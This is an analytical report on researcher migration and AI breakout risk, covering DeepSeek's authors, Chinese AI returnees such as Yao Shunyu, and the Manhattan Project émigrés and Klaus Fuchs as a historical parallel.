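A state may not need returnees if it has trained enough people itself. Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, tested this for DeepSeek. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to reconstruct the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could trace, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point.

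In June 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) published an update covering seven papers, up to DeepSeek's V4 model that April. The number of authors had risen to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Including the 85 whose affiliations are unknown, the share could be anywhere from 41 per cent, if none of them had stayed in China, to 65 per cent, if all of them had.

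OpenAlex is also unreliable about individuals. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include a charity for young children, Boston Children's Hospital and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. It has probably confused some authors with other people of the same name, which would make engineers who never left China appear to have spent time in America. It could also miss time abroad, for example if someone took a master's degree in California without publishing anything. The Economist looked at degrees and found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston's data list at least two of those contributors at American universities, perhaps because they visited without taking a degree, or perhaps in error.

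Foreign experience is more common among DeepSeek's core researchers. Only ten of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers are in the China-only group. In the earlier study, half of the 28 regular authors with known careers had spent time abroad. If a policy had kept everyone with foreign experience from returning, DeepSeek would have lost a larger share of its core than of its wider staff.

It is less clear that they brought home anything secret. Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the country. Most of the institutions listed for the 49 are universities. Google is the only developer of frontier models among them, and it is listed for just one author, whom OpenAlex still placed there in 2025. On this evidence, DeepSeek's returnees brought back academic training and contacts, much of which they could also have got from papers and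 collaborators. OpenAlex could have missed a job at a secretive laboratory, though, because people there often publish nothing.

Researchers in China can also learn from foreign firms without emigrating. Metz and Tan note that Microsoft has long run research laboratories in China and has shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers since 2018.

Zegart and Johnston treat their findings as a warning that the United States is losing its advantage in talent. The findings also mean that controls on returnees could do little to stop a Chinese breakout from an agreement to forgo frontier AI. China already has hundreds of people who have built models close to the frontier, and most of them would still be there even if nobody ever came back from abroad. Returnees would mainly bring these researchers' methods up to date.

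Other countries depend much more on people abroad. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, nearly all authors with first degrees from India had left the country, and in 2022 about four-fifths were working abroad. If India promised to forgo frontier AI, most of the people best able to help it break that promise would first have to move home. Controls on returnees could therefore slow an Indian breakout far more than a Chinese one.

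## Career-tracking studies: who returns to China and what changes

Measuring how many researchers move requires following the same people over time, because head counts show only how many could. Sheehan and Zhuang made the main attempt to do this in AI. They took the 100 China-educated researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors and looked up where each worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

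Forty-one of the 87 worked for US companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Of the ten who left for Chinese institutions, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups and two took senior posts at large technology companies. In Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called the American record of keeping these people "honestly quite surprising", given several years of visa restrictions and prosecutions of Chinese scientists.

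### What ten departures can show

Ten departures out of 100 in about six years is roughly 1.7 per cent a year. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 5.5 to 17.4 per cent for the whole period, or from 0.9 to 3.1 per cent a year.

Earlier head counts suggested that Google, Meta and OpenAI might have credited between 325 and 760 China-educated people on their models. If these people left for China at 1.7 per cent a year, between six and 13 would go each year, and about 50 to 120 would have left after ten years. That is far fewer than a mass return, but it would be enough to staff much of a new laboratory, since DeepSeek credited only 199 people on its V3 model.

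The rate may not apply to frontier companies, since fewer than half of those who stayed worked for companies. It was also measured among people who had good jobs in the United States and were free to keep them. If the United States promised to forgo frontier AI, many of those jobs would disappear, and a rate measured before the promise would be of little use in predicting what happened next.

The study classifies people by employer, and someone who works for a Chinese company may work outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle, according to Nikkei Asia.

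### People missing from the 2019 group

The follow-up includes only people who were already working or studying in the United States in 2019, so it leaves out the many who arrived later. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* infers from the profiles of Chinese-affiliated authors at three top conferences that 164 of them finished a doctorate in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. The recent graduates face a different choice from the 2019 group, because American visas have become harder to get and Chinese companies now offer frontier work. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

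Six years may also be too short a follow-up. The Atlas suggests that researchers who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. Someone who presented a paper as a student in 2019 and graduated in 2021 would not reach that stage until 2028. But this evidence comes from older graduates, who may have returned when they did because China's AI industry began growing quickly then, rather than because of their career stage. If so, younger researchers could return sooner.

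Researchers who never left China are missing too. In the Carnegie Endowment's count of more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025, 69 per cent of those educated in China worked there, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The same has happened outside AI. Udesky (2026), in *The number of China’s elite scientists who have been trained abroad*, reports that most of the country's elite researchers have spent their whole careers there.

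The Economist found that the share of China-educated NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. These figures and Sheehan and Zhuang's ten per cent measure different things. The Economist included people who had studied in any foreign country and returned at any time, while Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who had not yet left the United States.

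The Economist could also only find researchers who still published. Suppose 16 out of every 100 foreign-trained researchers returned and kept publishing, while half of the other 84 joined secretive American companies and stopped. The returnees would then make up 16 of the 58 people still publishing, or 28 per cent. Part of the rise since 2019 could therefore come from researchers at American companies no longer publishing.

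The conference data show little sign of a mass departure. The Carnegie Endowment found that the China-educated share of authors working in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, whereas The Economist's smaller sample had suggested a slight fall. For every American-educated author working in China, 30 China-educated authors worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

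### Where the 2026 figures come from

News reports in 2026 described a much more dramatic shift. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers are leaving the US "in their thousands". Its main figure is the number of scientists returning to China, which rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The article also cites Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of 100 AI researchers stayed in the US.

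The 1,409 figure comes from a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarizes. They counted scientists with Chinese names whose address on papers changed from another country to China. Only a little over half of the nearly 10,000 returnees since 2004 came from the United States. The papers were in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science journals, so the figure does not directly measure returns among AI researchers. It is also a count rather than a rate. Calculating a rate would require the number of Chinese scientists abroad who could have returned each year, which probably grew a great deal over the 18 years.

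A Wall Street Journal story, cited in Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Talent Leaving Trump-Era U.S. for Home*, said that more than 1,400 US-trained Chinese scientists returned in 2021, 22 per cent more than the year before. The Journal took this figure from the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group. *5 prominent Chinese scholars return home after decades at top US institutions* (Khanh Linh and Minh Nga, 2026) cites the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences for a total of about 20,000 ethnic Chinese scientists who left the United States between 2010 and 2021. Both numbers come from research by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, so they are not independent. They cover all sciences, and the larger one includes people who went to countries other than China. Neither count goes beyond 2022, although the articles use them to describe 2026.

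Newser's *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026) reports two more recent figures from the Wall Street Journal. The recruitment site Zhaopin reported that the number of recent graduates returning to China for work rose 12 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but this growth rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many graduated abroad in each year. LinkedIn surveyed more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, and 59 per cent said they planned to return, compared with 38 per cent a year earlier. The survey avoids that problem by giving the share of students who planned to return, but plans made during a doctorate often change.

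Other reports only list names. Times Higher Education mentions "more than a dozen" prominent departures in 2026, and South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first plant identification app. Sheehan and Zhuang also found ten people, but they could calculate a rate because those ten came from a known group of 100.

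According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, more than 90 per cent of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, as of 2023, the share was about 83 per cent. The proportion leaving within five years has therefore risen from under 10 to about 17 per cent. If AI researchers have followed the same trend, the 1.7 per cent yearly rate is probably now too low, though not by a factor of ten.

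### What returnees change

Even a few returnees could have a large effect if they improve the work of the scientists around them. Ru and colleagues tested this using more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 by over 1.2 million scholars. They scored each scientist's quality by citations, adjusted for the number of co-authors and compared with others who published in the same year.

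Scientists who work with returnees may improve just because they have joined an international network. To separate this effect from that of working with a returnee, Ru and colleagues looked at scientists in China who had co-authors abroad before they first wrote a paper with a returnee. In the year of that first paper, these scientists' quality score rose by about 8 per cent. Three years later it was about 15 per cent higher.

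They then looked at scientists who had never published with a returnee or anyone abroad. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with an increase of about 17 per cent in these scientists' scores, after allowing for how strong the institution already was. The association was weaker among local scientists as a whole.

It is odd that having a returnee nearby should help as much as working with one. This may be partly because scientists without outside contacts start from lower scores, so the same improvement is a larger percentage. Returnees may also choose institutions that are already improving. A university with a large new grant can hire a returnee, buy equipment and recruit better local staff in the same year, and this would not show in its past strength. The result for direct collaborators is more convincing, but returnees also choose whom to work with and may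 pick people whose careers are about to advance quickly.

Between 2003 and 2022, the more cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States became more likely to return to China relative to the less cited half, by about three percentage points. Chemistry accounts for almost all of this change. Returning chemists later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs.

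A study in Science, reported in Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), found that young scientists recruited by a Chinese government programme went on to publish more than comparable scientists who stayed overseas. The study attributed this largely to bigger teams and budgets. A state that had promised to forgo frontier AI would have to hide such teams and budgets if it wanted returnees to do frontier work.

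It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI companies. Ru and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences, so they might not appear in AI. They think returnees may contribute specialized expertise, foreign contacts and familiarity with how elite journals work, though the last of these doesn't help train a model. Most earlier research on skilled returnees concerns academics and entrepreneurs, as VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* notes, and company engineers may be different.

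Returnees may also have larger effects in AI than in fields like chemistry, where someone who learns a better technique can improve the work of one laboratory. A returnee who runs a company's model training can change how it uses thousands of chips and tell hundreds of colleagues which experiments to skip. Citation scores would not capture this, especially if the company published nothing.

By contrast, Hannas, Chang and Chou argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that a return may not even serve China's interests, because China can also benefit from scientists who stay abroad. The argument has some force for AI, where methods go out of date within months and a researcher who leaves an American company for China stops learning its new ones. But a researcher who stays can pass on unpublished methods only by breaking the company's rules, and perhaps the law.

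Sheehan gives a different reason not to worry about returnees. He told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that it is hard to imagine any theft matching that contribution. This is a good argument for letting them work in the United States, but it is less reassuring about a promise to forgo frontier AI, because a returnee's knowledge would be just as useful in a breakout no matter how much they had done for an American employer.

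### Yang Zhilin, Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu

Individual careers can show what returnees do, although reporters mostly write about the successful ones. Yang Zhilin is the best-known of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. By late 2025 the company had raised more than a billion dollars. Wolman (2026) writes in *Another AI Genius Has Left the US* that its Kimi K3 model astonished experts in July 2026.

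Yang probably took few American company secrets with him. His best-known papers, on the language models Transformer-XL and XLNet, appeared in 2019 along with their code. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, but he had co-founded Recurrent AI in Beijing in 2016 and had worked on Chinese language models before starting Moonshot. He was therefore away from American companies for most of the period in which they stopped publishing their methods. He did bring excellent training, a reputation that attracted investors and staff, and contacts among leading researchers. Moonshot releases its models openly, and many American start-ups now build on them.

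Wu Yonghui is more likely to have known valuable secrets. He spent about 17 years at Google and was a vice-president at Google DeepMind before he joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. Much of his earlier work is public, including a 2016 paper on Google's neural translation system, but someone that senior would also have known unpublished results from large training runs, including which ideas had failed. There is no public evidence of what he used at ByteDance. If he advised against an experiment because he expected it to fail, outsiders might find no sign of it.

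Two AI researchers named Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua. One, a physicist by training, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025 without returning to China. The other is now chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat. He earned his doctorate at Princeton, where he developed ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools. At OpenAI he worked on the agents Operator and Deep Research. Tencent spent more than a year recruiting him before he joined in December 2025, according to *Yao Shunyu, Who Runs Tencent's AI, Sat Down Next to Pony Ma* (Lingtai LT, 2026).

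*After Yao Shunyu, Another Former OpenAI Researcher Joins Tencent* (Zheng, 2026) describes in unusual detail what Yao changed at Tencent. The company's AI team had cared a great deal about public rankings, and Yao made user experience the goal instead. He had the team design the model together with Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot app, and threw out a large amount of training data that he considered useless. Tencent released a preview of the resulting model, Hy3, in April 2026 and the full version by early July. In Tencent's own tests, the full version made half as many common-sense errors as the preview, with the same number of parameters.

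Most of this was already public. ReAct appeared in 2022, while Yao was still at Princeton. In April 2025, he argued in his essay "The Second Half" that AI researchers should worry less about beating benchmarks and more about real-world usefulness. Anyone at Tencent could have read it, but the company apparently needed someone with the authority to act on it.

The choice of data is the part most likely to have drawn on unpublished experience. Patel and Han found that better data had saved more compute in small training runs than better model recipes had. Someone who has seen a leading company filter its data may know what to discard. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that she would worry about tacit knowledge, such as how to identify the most useful research questions. Yao's changes at Tencent are more consistent with the use of tacit knowledge than with the theft of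 a secret formula.

It is hard to say how much difference Yao made, because Tencent also put more computing power into the later stages of training Hy3, and other Chinese companies improved their models over the same months. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, reports that in June 2026 Yao was still answering concerns that Tencent lagged behind.

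One recruit can lead to another, and an estimate that treats each return as a separate event would miss this effect. In July 2026 Tencent hired Yonglong Tian, a former colleague of Yao's who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By September he was head of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

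Tencent has also lost people to American companies. Yao Xingchen, who led the first and largest stage of training for its language models, left in July 2026 to join Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, for considerably more money, according to *Former Tencent Pre-training Lead Reportedly Joins AI Company Founded by OpenAI's Ex-CTO* (Yang Liang, 2026). If China alone had promised to forgo frontier AI, a move like his would take recent experience of large training runs to a country still developing frontier AI, unless China stopped him from leaving.

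## A historical case: émigré scientists and the Manhattan Project

The history of the atomic bomb can help show whether a few migrants decide which state gets a technology first. Recent careers in AI, such as Yao Shunyu's, can't yet show this because nobody knows how the competition will end. In the 1930s, Germany and Italy drove out many of their physicists. Some of these émigrés persuaded Britain and the United States to take the bomb seriously, then helped build it in the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that began in 1942.

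### The expulsions of 1933 and 1938

On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service. It applied to anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent. Most German professors were civil servants, and further decrees extended the law to other university researchers. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) cites a 1937 count of 1,111 researchers who lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, about 15 per cent of the 7,266 at German universities. Waldinger calculates that 13.6 per cent of physicists, 13.1 per cent of chemists and 18.3 per cent of mathematicians lost their posts. Only about 0.7 per cent of the German population was Jewish.

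The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since 1914 or had fought at the front in the First World War. Some of them left anyway, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber. The government ended the exemption in 1935.

Italy passed its racial laws in the autumn of 1938. *Italian scientific migration to the United States of America* (Gissi, 2010) reports that about 100 full professors and 200 lecturers without chairs lost their positions. Only a few of them were physicists, but the laws broke up Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, which had pioneered the study of neutron collisions with atomic nuclei. Fermi and Emilio Segrè went to the United States. Franco Rasetti, who was not Jewish, also chose to leave and went to Canada, where he later declined to work on the bomb.

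Fermi was not Jewish either, but his wife Laura was. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) describes a letter that Fermi sent to Columbia University in New York on 4 September 1938, asking whether a position it had offered him two years earlier was still open. The position was open, and that December the family travelled to Stockholm for his Nobel Prize and went on to America instead of returning to Rome.

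Few others had a job offer waiting. The United States had strict immigration quotas and thousands of unemployed academics of its own, so private foundations paid for many of the posts. According to Gissi, the Rockefeller Foundation spent $1.4 million on 303 displaced scholars between 1933 and 1945, or about $4,600 each.

### What the émigrés contributed

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Berlin for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could set off a reaction that released two more neutrons, each of those could set off another, and the energy released would grow exponentially. He filed a patent on the idea in 1934, although nobody yet knew of an element that would behave this way. At the end of 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Their former colleague Lise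 Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split.

By 1939 Szilard was in New York. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb, and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Roosevelt set up a committee, which granted $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Fermi and Szilard used such materials to build test reactors at Columbia. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a stack of about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian, led the group that designed the much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which turned uranium into plutonium for bombs.

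Other émigrés worked at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, ran its theoretical division. Edward Teller, who had left Göttingen, spent much of his time on the hydrogen bomb, which did not contribute to the war effort. In April 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors would start to react too early in the simplest type of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. Los Alamos had to switch to implosion, a much harder design that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The mathematician John von Neumann helped design the explosive charges, and Rudolf Peierls led a group that calculated how the implosion would unfold.

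The expulsions did not cause all of these moves. Von Neumann had been dividing his time between Berlin and Princeton since 1930, and Peierls was already abroad on a fellowship when Hitler came to power. For them, the new laws mostly removed any chance of a career in Germany.

### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

Frisch and Peierls did their most important work before they reached America. In early 1940 both were at the University of Birmingham, where the head of physics, Mark Oliphant, was helping to develop radar. Roff (2019), in *Making the Jitterbug Work*, notes that neither had clearance to join him. Peierls became a British citizen that February, but a chapter on his war years, *1940–45*, records that limits on his research continued to cause problems throughout the first year of the war. A security rule meant to keep foreigners away from radar, the most valuable secret, left both men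 free to think about a bomb, partly because the government thought fission unimportant. According to *The British Mission*, Britain had moved resources from fission to more promising defence work.

Most physicists then assumed that a uranium bomb would need tons of material. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without sustaining a chain reaction, and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which splits easily. Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a small lump loses too many for the reaction to keep going. The smallest mass that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass.

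Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated the critical radius of a metal sphere in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They assumed that each fission released 2.3 neutrons, and guessed how large a target a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. If that guess was right, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size would weigh about 600 grams. They suggested that a bomb might contain a kilogram of the metal, and estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite.

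The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, explains that Frisch and Peierls guessed that uranium nuclei were a larger target for neutrons than they are. This made their critical radius too small by a factor of about four and, because volume grows with the cube of the radius, their mass too small by a factor of 77. Reed had nonetheless judged their analysis "fundamentally sound" in an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). They were right that a bomb would need uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and that an aircraft could carry it.

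Underestimating how much uranium a bomb needed probably helped Frisch and Peierls make their case. They estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing one kilogram for a bomb would take ten days, but producing 46 kilograms would take well over a year, and a government at war might have been less interested in a bomb that took that long.

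Oliphant passed the memorandum on, and the British government formed a secret committee, MAUD, to examine it. The committee at first excluded Frisch and Peierls because they were refugees, though its chairman made them consultants. In the summer of 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and Winston Churchill became the first national leader to approve a programme to build one.

*Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) describes how the idea then reached the Americans. Britain had sent the committee's findings to Washington but heard little back. Oliphant flew over in August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and found that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, was preoccupied with secrecy. Oliphant told the committee members about the British results himself. In September he told Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large physics laboratory at Berkeley, and Robert Oppenheimer, later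 the scientific head of Los Alamos. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. In October 1941, Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that their countries coordinate the work.

### Measuring the loss and the gain

The dismissals also let economists study how a field changes when people leave it for reasons unrelated to their work. Waldinger collected data on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at Germany's 33 universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared scientists who had lost colleagues with those who had not.

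Scientists who stayed did not become measurably less productive when their departments lost people or when they lost colleagues in their own specialism. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced output by 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years. Ru and colleagues' figures suggested that Chinese returnees improved the work of local scientists who never published with them, but these results make that less likely.

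Departments as a whole still suffered. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the dismissals with Allied bombing damage. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output did not recover in the long run. The same percentage loss of physical facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing average ones. In related work, Waldinger traced the long decline mainly to weaker hires in later years.

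The main study of the receiving country is *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014). It covers chemists because physicists who worked on the bomb produced classified results and rarely patented them. According to a 2013 draft by Moser and colleagues, Germany and Austria had 535 academic chemists, of whom 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941. Twenty-six worked in the United States and another 26 in Britain.

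Moser and colleagues identified 166 fields in which German or Austrian chemists had taken out American patents. In the 60 fields where the émigrés held patents, American inventors' annual output nearly doubled after 1933, from 149 to 287 patents per field. In the other 106, it rose only from 218 to 249. These counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. After allowing for other differences between the fields, Moser and colleagues attributed a 31 per cent increase in American patenting to the émigrés.

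To check whether the émigrés had simply joined fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. The chemists could not have chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. With this method, the estimated effect rose to 71 per cent. The researchers think the first estimate was too low because antisemitism had kept many émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The size of the effect is uncertain, since many of the yearly estimates lost statistical significance once the analysis allowed for each field's earlier trend.

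Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields, and inventors already in them did not become more productive. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, so it is weak evidence of how fast an émigré can help with an urgent project. But it does show that a small flow can have large effects. The 26 chemists who reached the United States were less than 5 per cent of the German and Austrian total, about half the share of Sheehan and Zhuang's AI researchers who left for China.

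### Whether the bomb would have come later

The official American history called Britain's technical and engineering contribution "practically nil", even though the British team at Los Alamos included refugees such as Frisch and Peierls. Lee disagrees. The team never had more than about 30 scientists, but almost a third of its long-term members led research groups, and the project's director, General Leslie Groves, privately thanked them for "great contributions". Lee also points out that Americans had a political interest in presenting the bomb as their own achievement, and the British in exaggerating their part.

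Still, Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without British help. That is easy to accept, because Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a working reactor, so the Americans could have taken years longer and still been first. The conclusion also does not cover Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Bethe, who worked for the American side from the start.

It is harder to say whether the bomb would have been ready by the summer of 1945. The uranium bomb used the simple gun design, and its completion depended mainly on how quickly the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could enrich uranium. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly all that was available. Oak Ridge employed close to 75,000 people at its height and Hanford almost 51,000, and no physicist could have made up for a late start on factories of that size.

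The émigrés therefore probably affected the uranium bomb most by getting work on it started earlier. Roff writes that in 1941 James Conant, a leading American science administrator, still thought of the bomb as a weapon for the next war. If the American decision had come six months later and everything after it had slipped equally, the first bomb would have been ready in early 1946, after the planned date for the invasion of Japan. But the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 might have prompted a decision anyway, which would have shortened the delay.

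The plutonium bomb depended more on people than the uranium bomb did, because implosion was a hard scientific problem and émigrés did much of the theory. Without the émigrés, the plutonium bomb might well have been ready later, even if the uranium bomb had been ready on time.

Britain's experience shows that the knowledge was of little use without industry. Britain had Frisch and Peierls, and it produced the first sound calculation for a bomb and the first government decision to pursue one, but under German bombing and short of money it could not build the plants. Britain also soon lost its lead. Churchill took two months to answer Roosevelt's October 1941 offer to collaborate, and then answered coolly. By the middle of 1942 the Americans were ahead, and John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned that unless Britain used its knowledge soon "we shall be outstripped".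 When Churchill proposed an equal partnership that June, Roosevelt was no longer interested.

### Why Germany did not build one

Germany kept more than four-fifths of its physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and Hahn's discovery had given it an early start. Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied investigation into the German project, blamed its failure on the Nazis. He argued in *Alsos* (1947) that they had ruined German physics by driving out good scientists and interfering with the rest, and that those who remained were complacent and made basic mistakes.

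In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker gave more weight to a decision German army officials made in early 1942. They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war, which they expected to be short, so they kept the research going but did not fund an industrial programme. American officials had similar scientific information at about the same time, but they expected a longer war and had far more industrial capacity to spare.

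A German army report from February 1942 supports Walker. It estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive material, a range that includes the modern critical mass. The army had a better figure than Frisch and Peierls had given the British, and still chose not to build the plants. This makes it unlikely that Germany failed mainly because it lacked the scientists it had expelled.

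The expulsions may still have influenced that decision. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls went to their host governments uninvited because they feared a German bomb. Germany had fewer scientists of that quality left, and those who remained did not press as hard for a crash programme. Even if they had, a country fighting the Soviet Union, and soon under heavy bombing, would have struggled to build anything like Oak Ridge.

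### Klaus Fuchs

The knowledge that émigrés brought to Britain and America later reached the Soviet Union through another émigré, Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Peierls hired him as an assistant at Birmingham in 1941. The British security service cleared him, Britain made him a citizen, and in 1944 he went to Los Alamos with the British team. According to Physics World, Fuchs passed secrets to Moscow for seven years. They included the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied closely for its first test in August 1949.

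Fuchs helped the Soviet Union without moving there. He handed written information to couriers, so among the routes described earlier, his was closest to that of an employee who copies files, except that he kept his job. After the war he became head of physics at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment. American codebreakers found evidence against him in Soviet cables in 1949, and he confessed the following year. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

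How much time Fuchs saved the Soviet programme is disputed. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years, and the Nuclear Museum cites experts who put it at one to two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said one or two years at most in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He stressed that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves.

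Others think the information mattered more. Fuchs's biographer Frank Close judges that it formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers also claimed that their material had made the bomb possible. Angry Soviet scientists responded by publishing secret records of their own work. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them off false trails but said it had left them many questions to solve. Both groups were defending their own reputations, so neither was neutral.

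The disagreement is partly between claims about how far the Soviet bomb relied on Fuchs's design and claims about how much time the design saved. The Soviet Union could have based its bomb on the design and still have saved only a year or two, if making plutonium took most of the time. A recent estimate in History Today puts the first Soviet test without Fuchs between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. In 1946, the CIA had forecast a first test between 1950 and 1953. Removing Fuchs alone might have made even less difference, because Moscow had other sources. British government historians, in *What's the context* (2020), treat his case as one part of a much broader espionage campaign.

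Materials could save as much time as secrets. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, thought the uranium had saved about a year.

### How far the case resembles AI

Frisch and Peierls needed only published physics and a few pages of arithmetic to get their result, but using it took enormous factories. New AI methods can similarly take few resources to invent but many to exploit. If a state that had promised to forgo frontier AI recruited experts but had no large supply of chips, it would be in much the same position as Britain in 1942. If it had hidden data centres, it would be more like the Soviet Union, whose own large programme allowed it to use a stolen design to build a bomb sooner.

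Most of the émigrés of the 1930s left before anyone had discovered fission, so they had no German bomb secrets. They brought excellent training, as most of DeepSeek's returnees probably did. Fuchs is much more like a researcher who leaves a frontier AI company today, since he knew which designs worked and which had failed. Stolen model weights would be more valuable than anything Fuchs passed on, because the thief could run the model at once, whereas a bomb design is useless without plutonium.

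Persecution forced many of the émigrés out at once and kept them from going back, while most AI researchers can choose among several countries. A ban on frontier research would end some researchers' work, but it would not take away their safety or citizenship, and they could take other jobs at home. Fewer of them would probably leave than if the state persecuted them.

No government had promised to forgo the bomb, so the case cannot show whether émigrés would undermine an agreement that states had signed and were trying to enforce. The nearest thing to restraint was Szilard's attempt in early 1939 to persuade fellow physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring.

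The case does suggest that migrants can affect an agreement through politics as well as technical work. Szilard and Frisch pushed their new countries towards a bomb because they believed the state they had fled might be building one. Researchers who left a forgoing state convinced that it was cheating could do the same, though good verification would give them less reason to. But fear may matter more for starting a programme than for keeping it going. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

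## Case histories of controls on nuclear scientists since 1945

After the war, governments that had gained from other countries' physicists began trying to control where nuclear know-how went next. The table summarizes five cases, showing what the government controlled, what the scientists could take with them, what happened, and whether the control explains the outcome. One case, Qian Xuesen's, concerns rockets rather than bombs.

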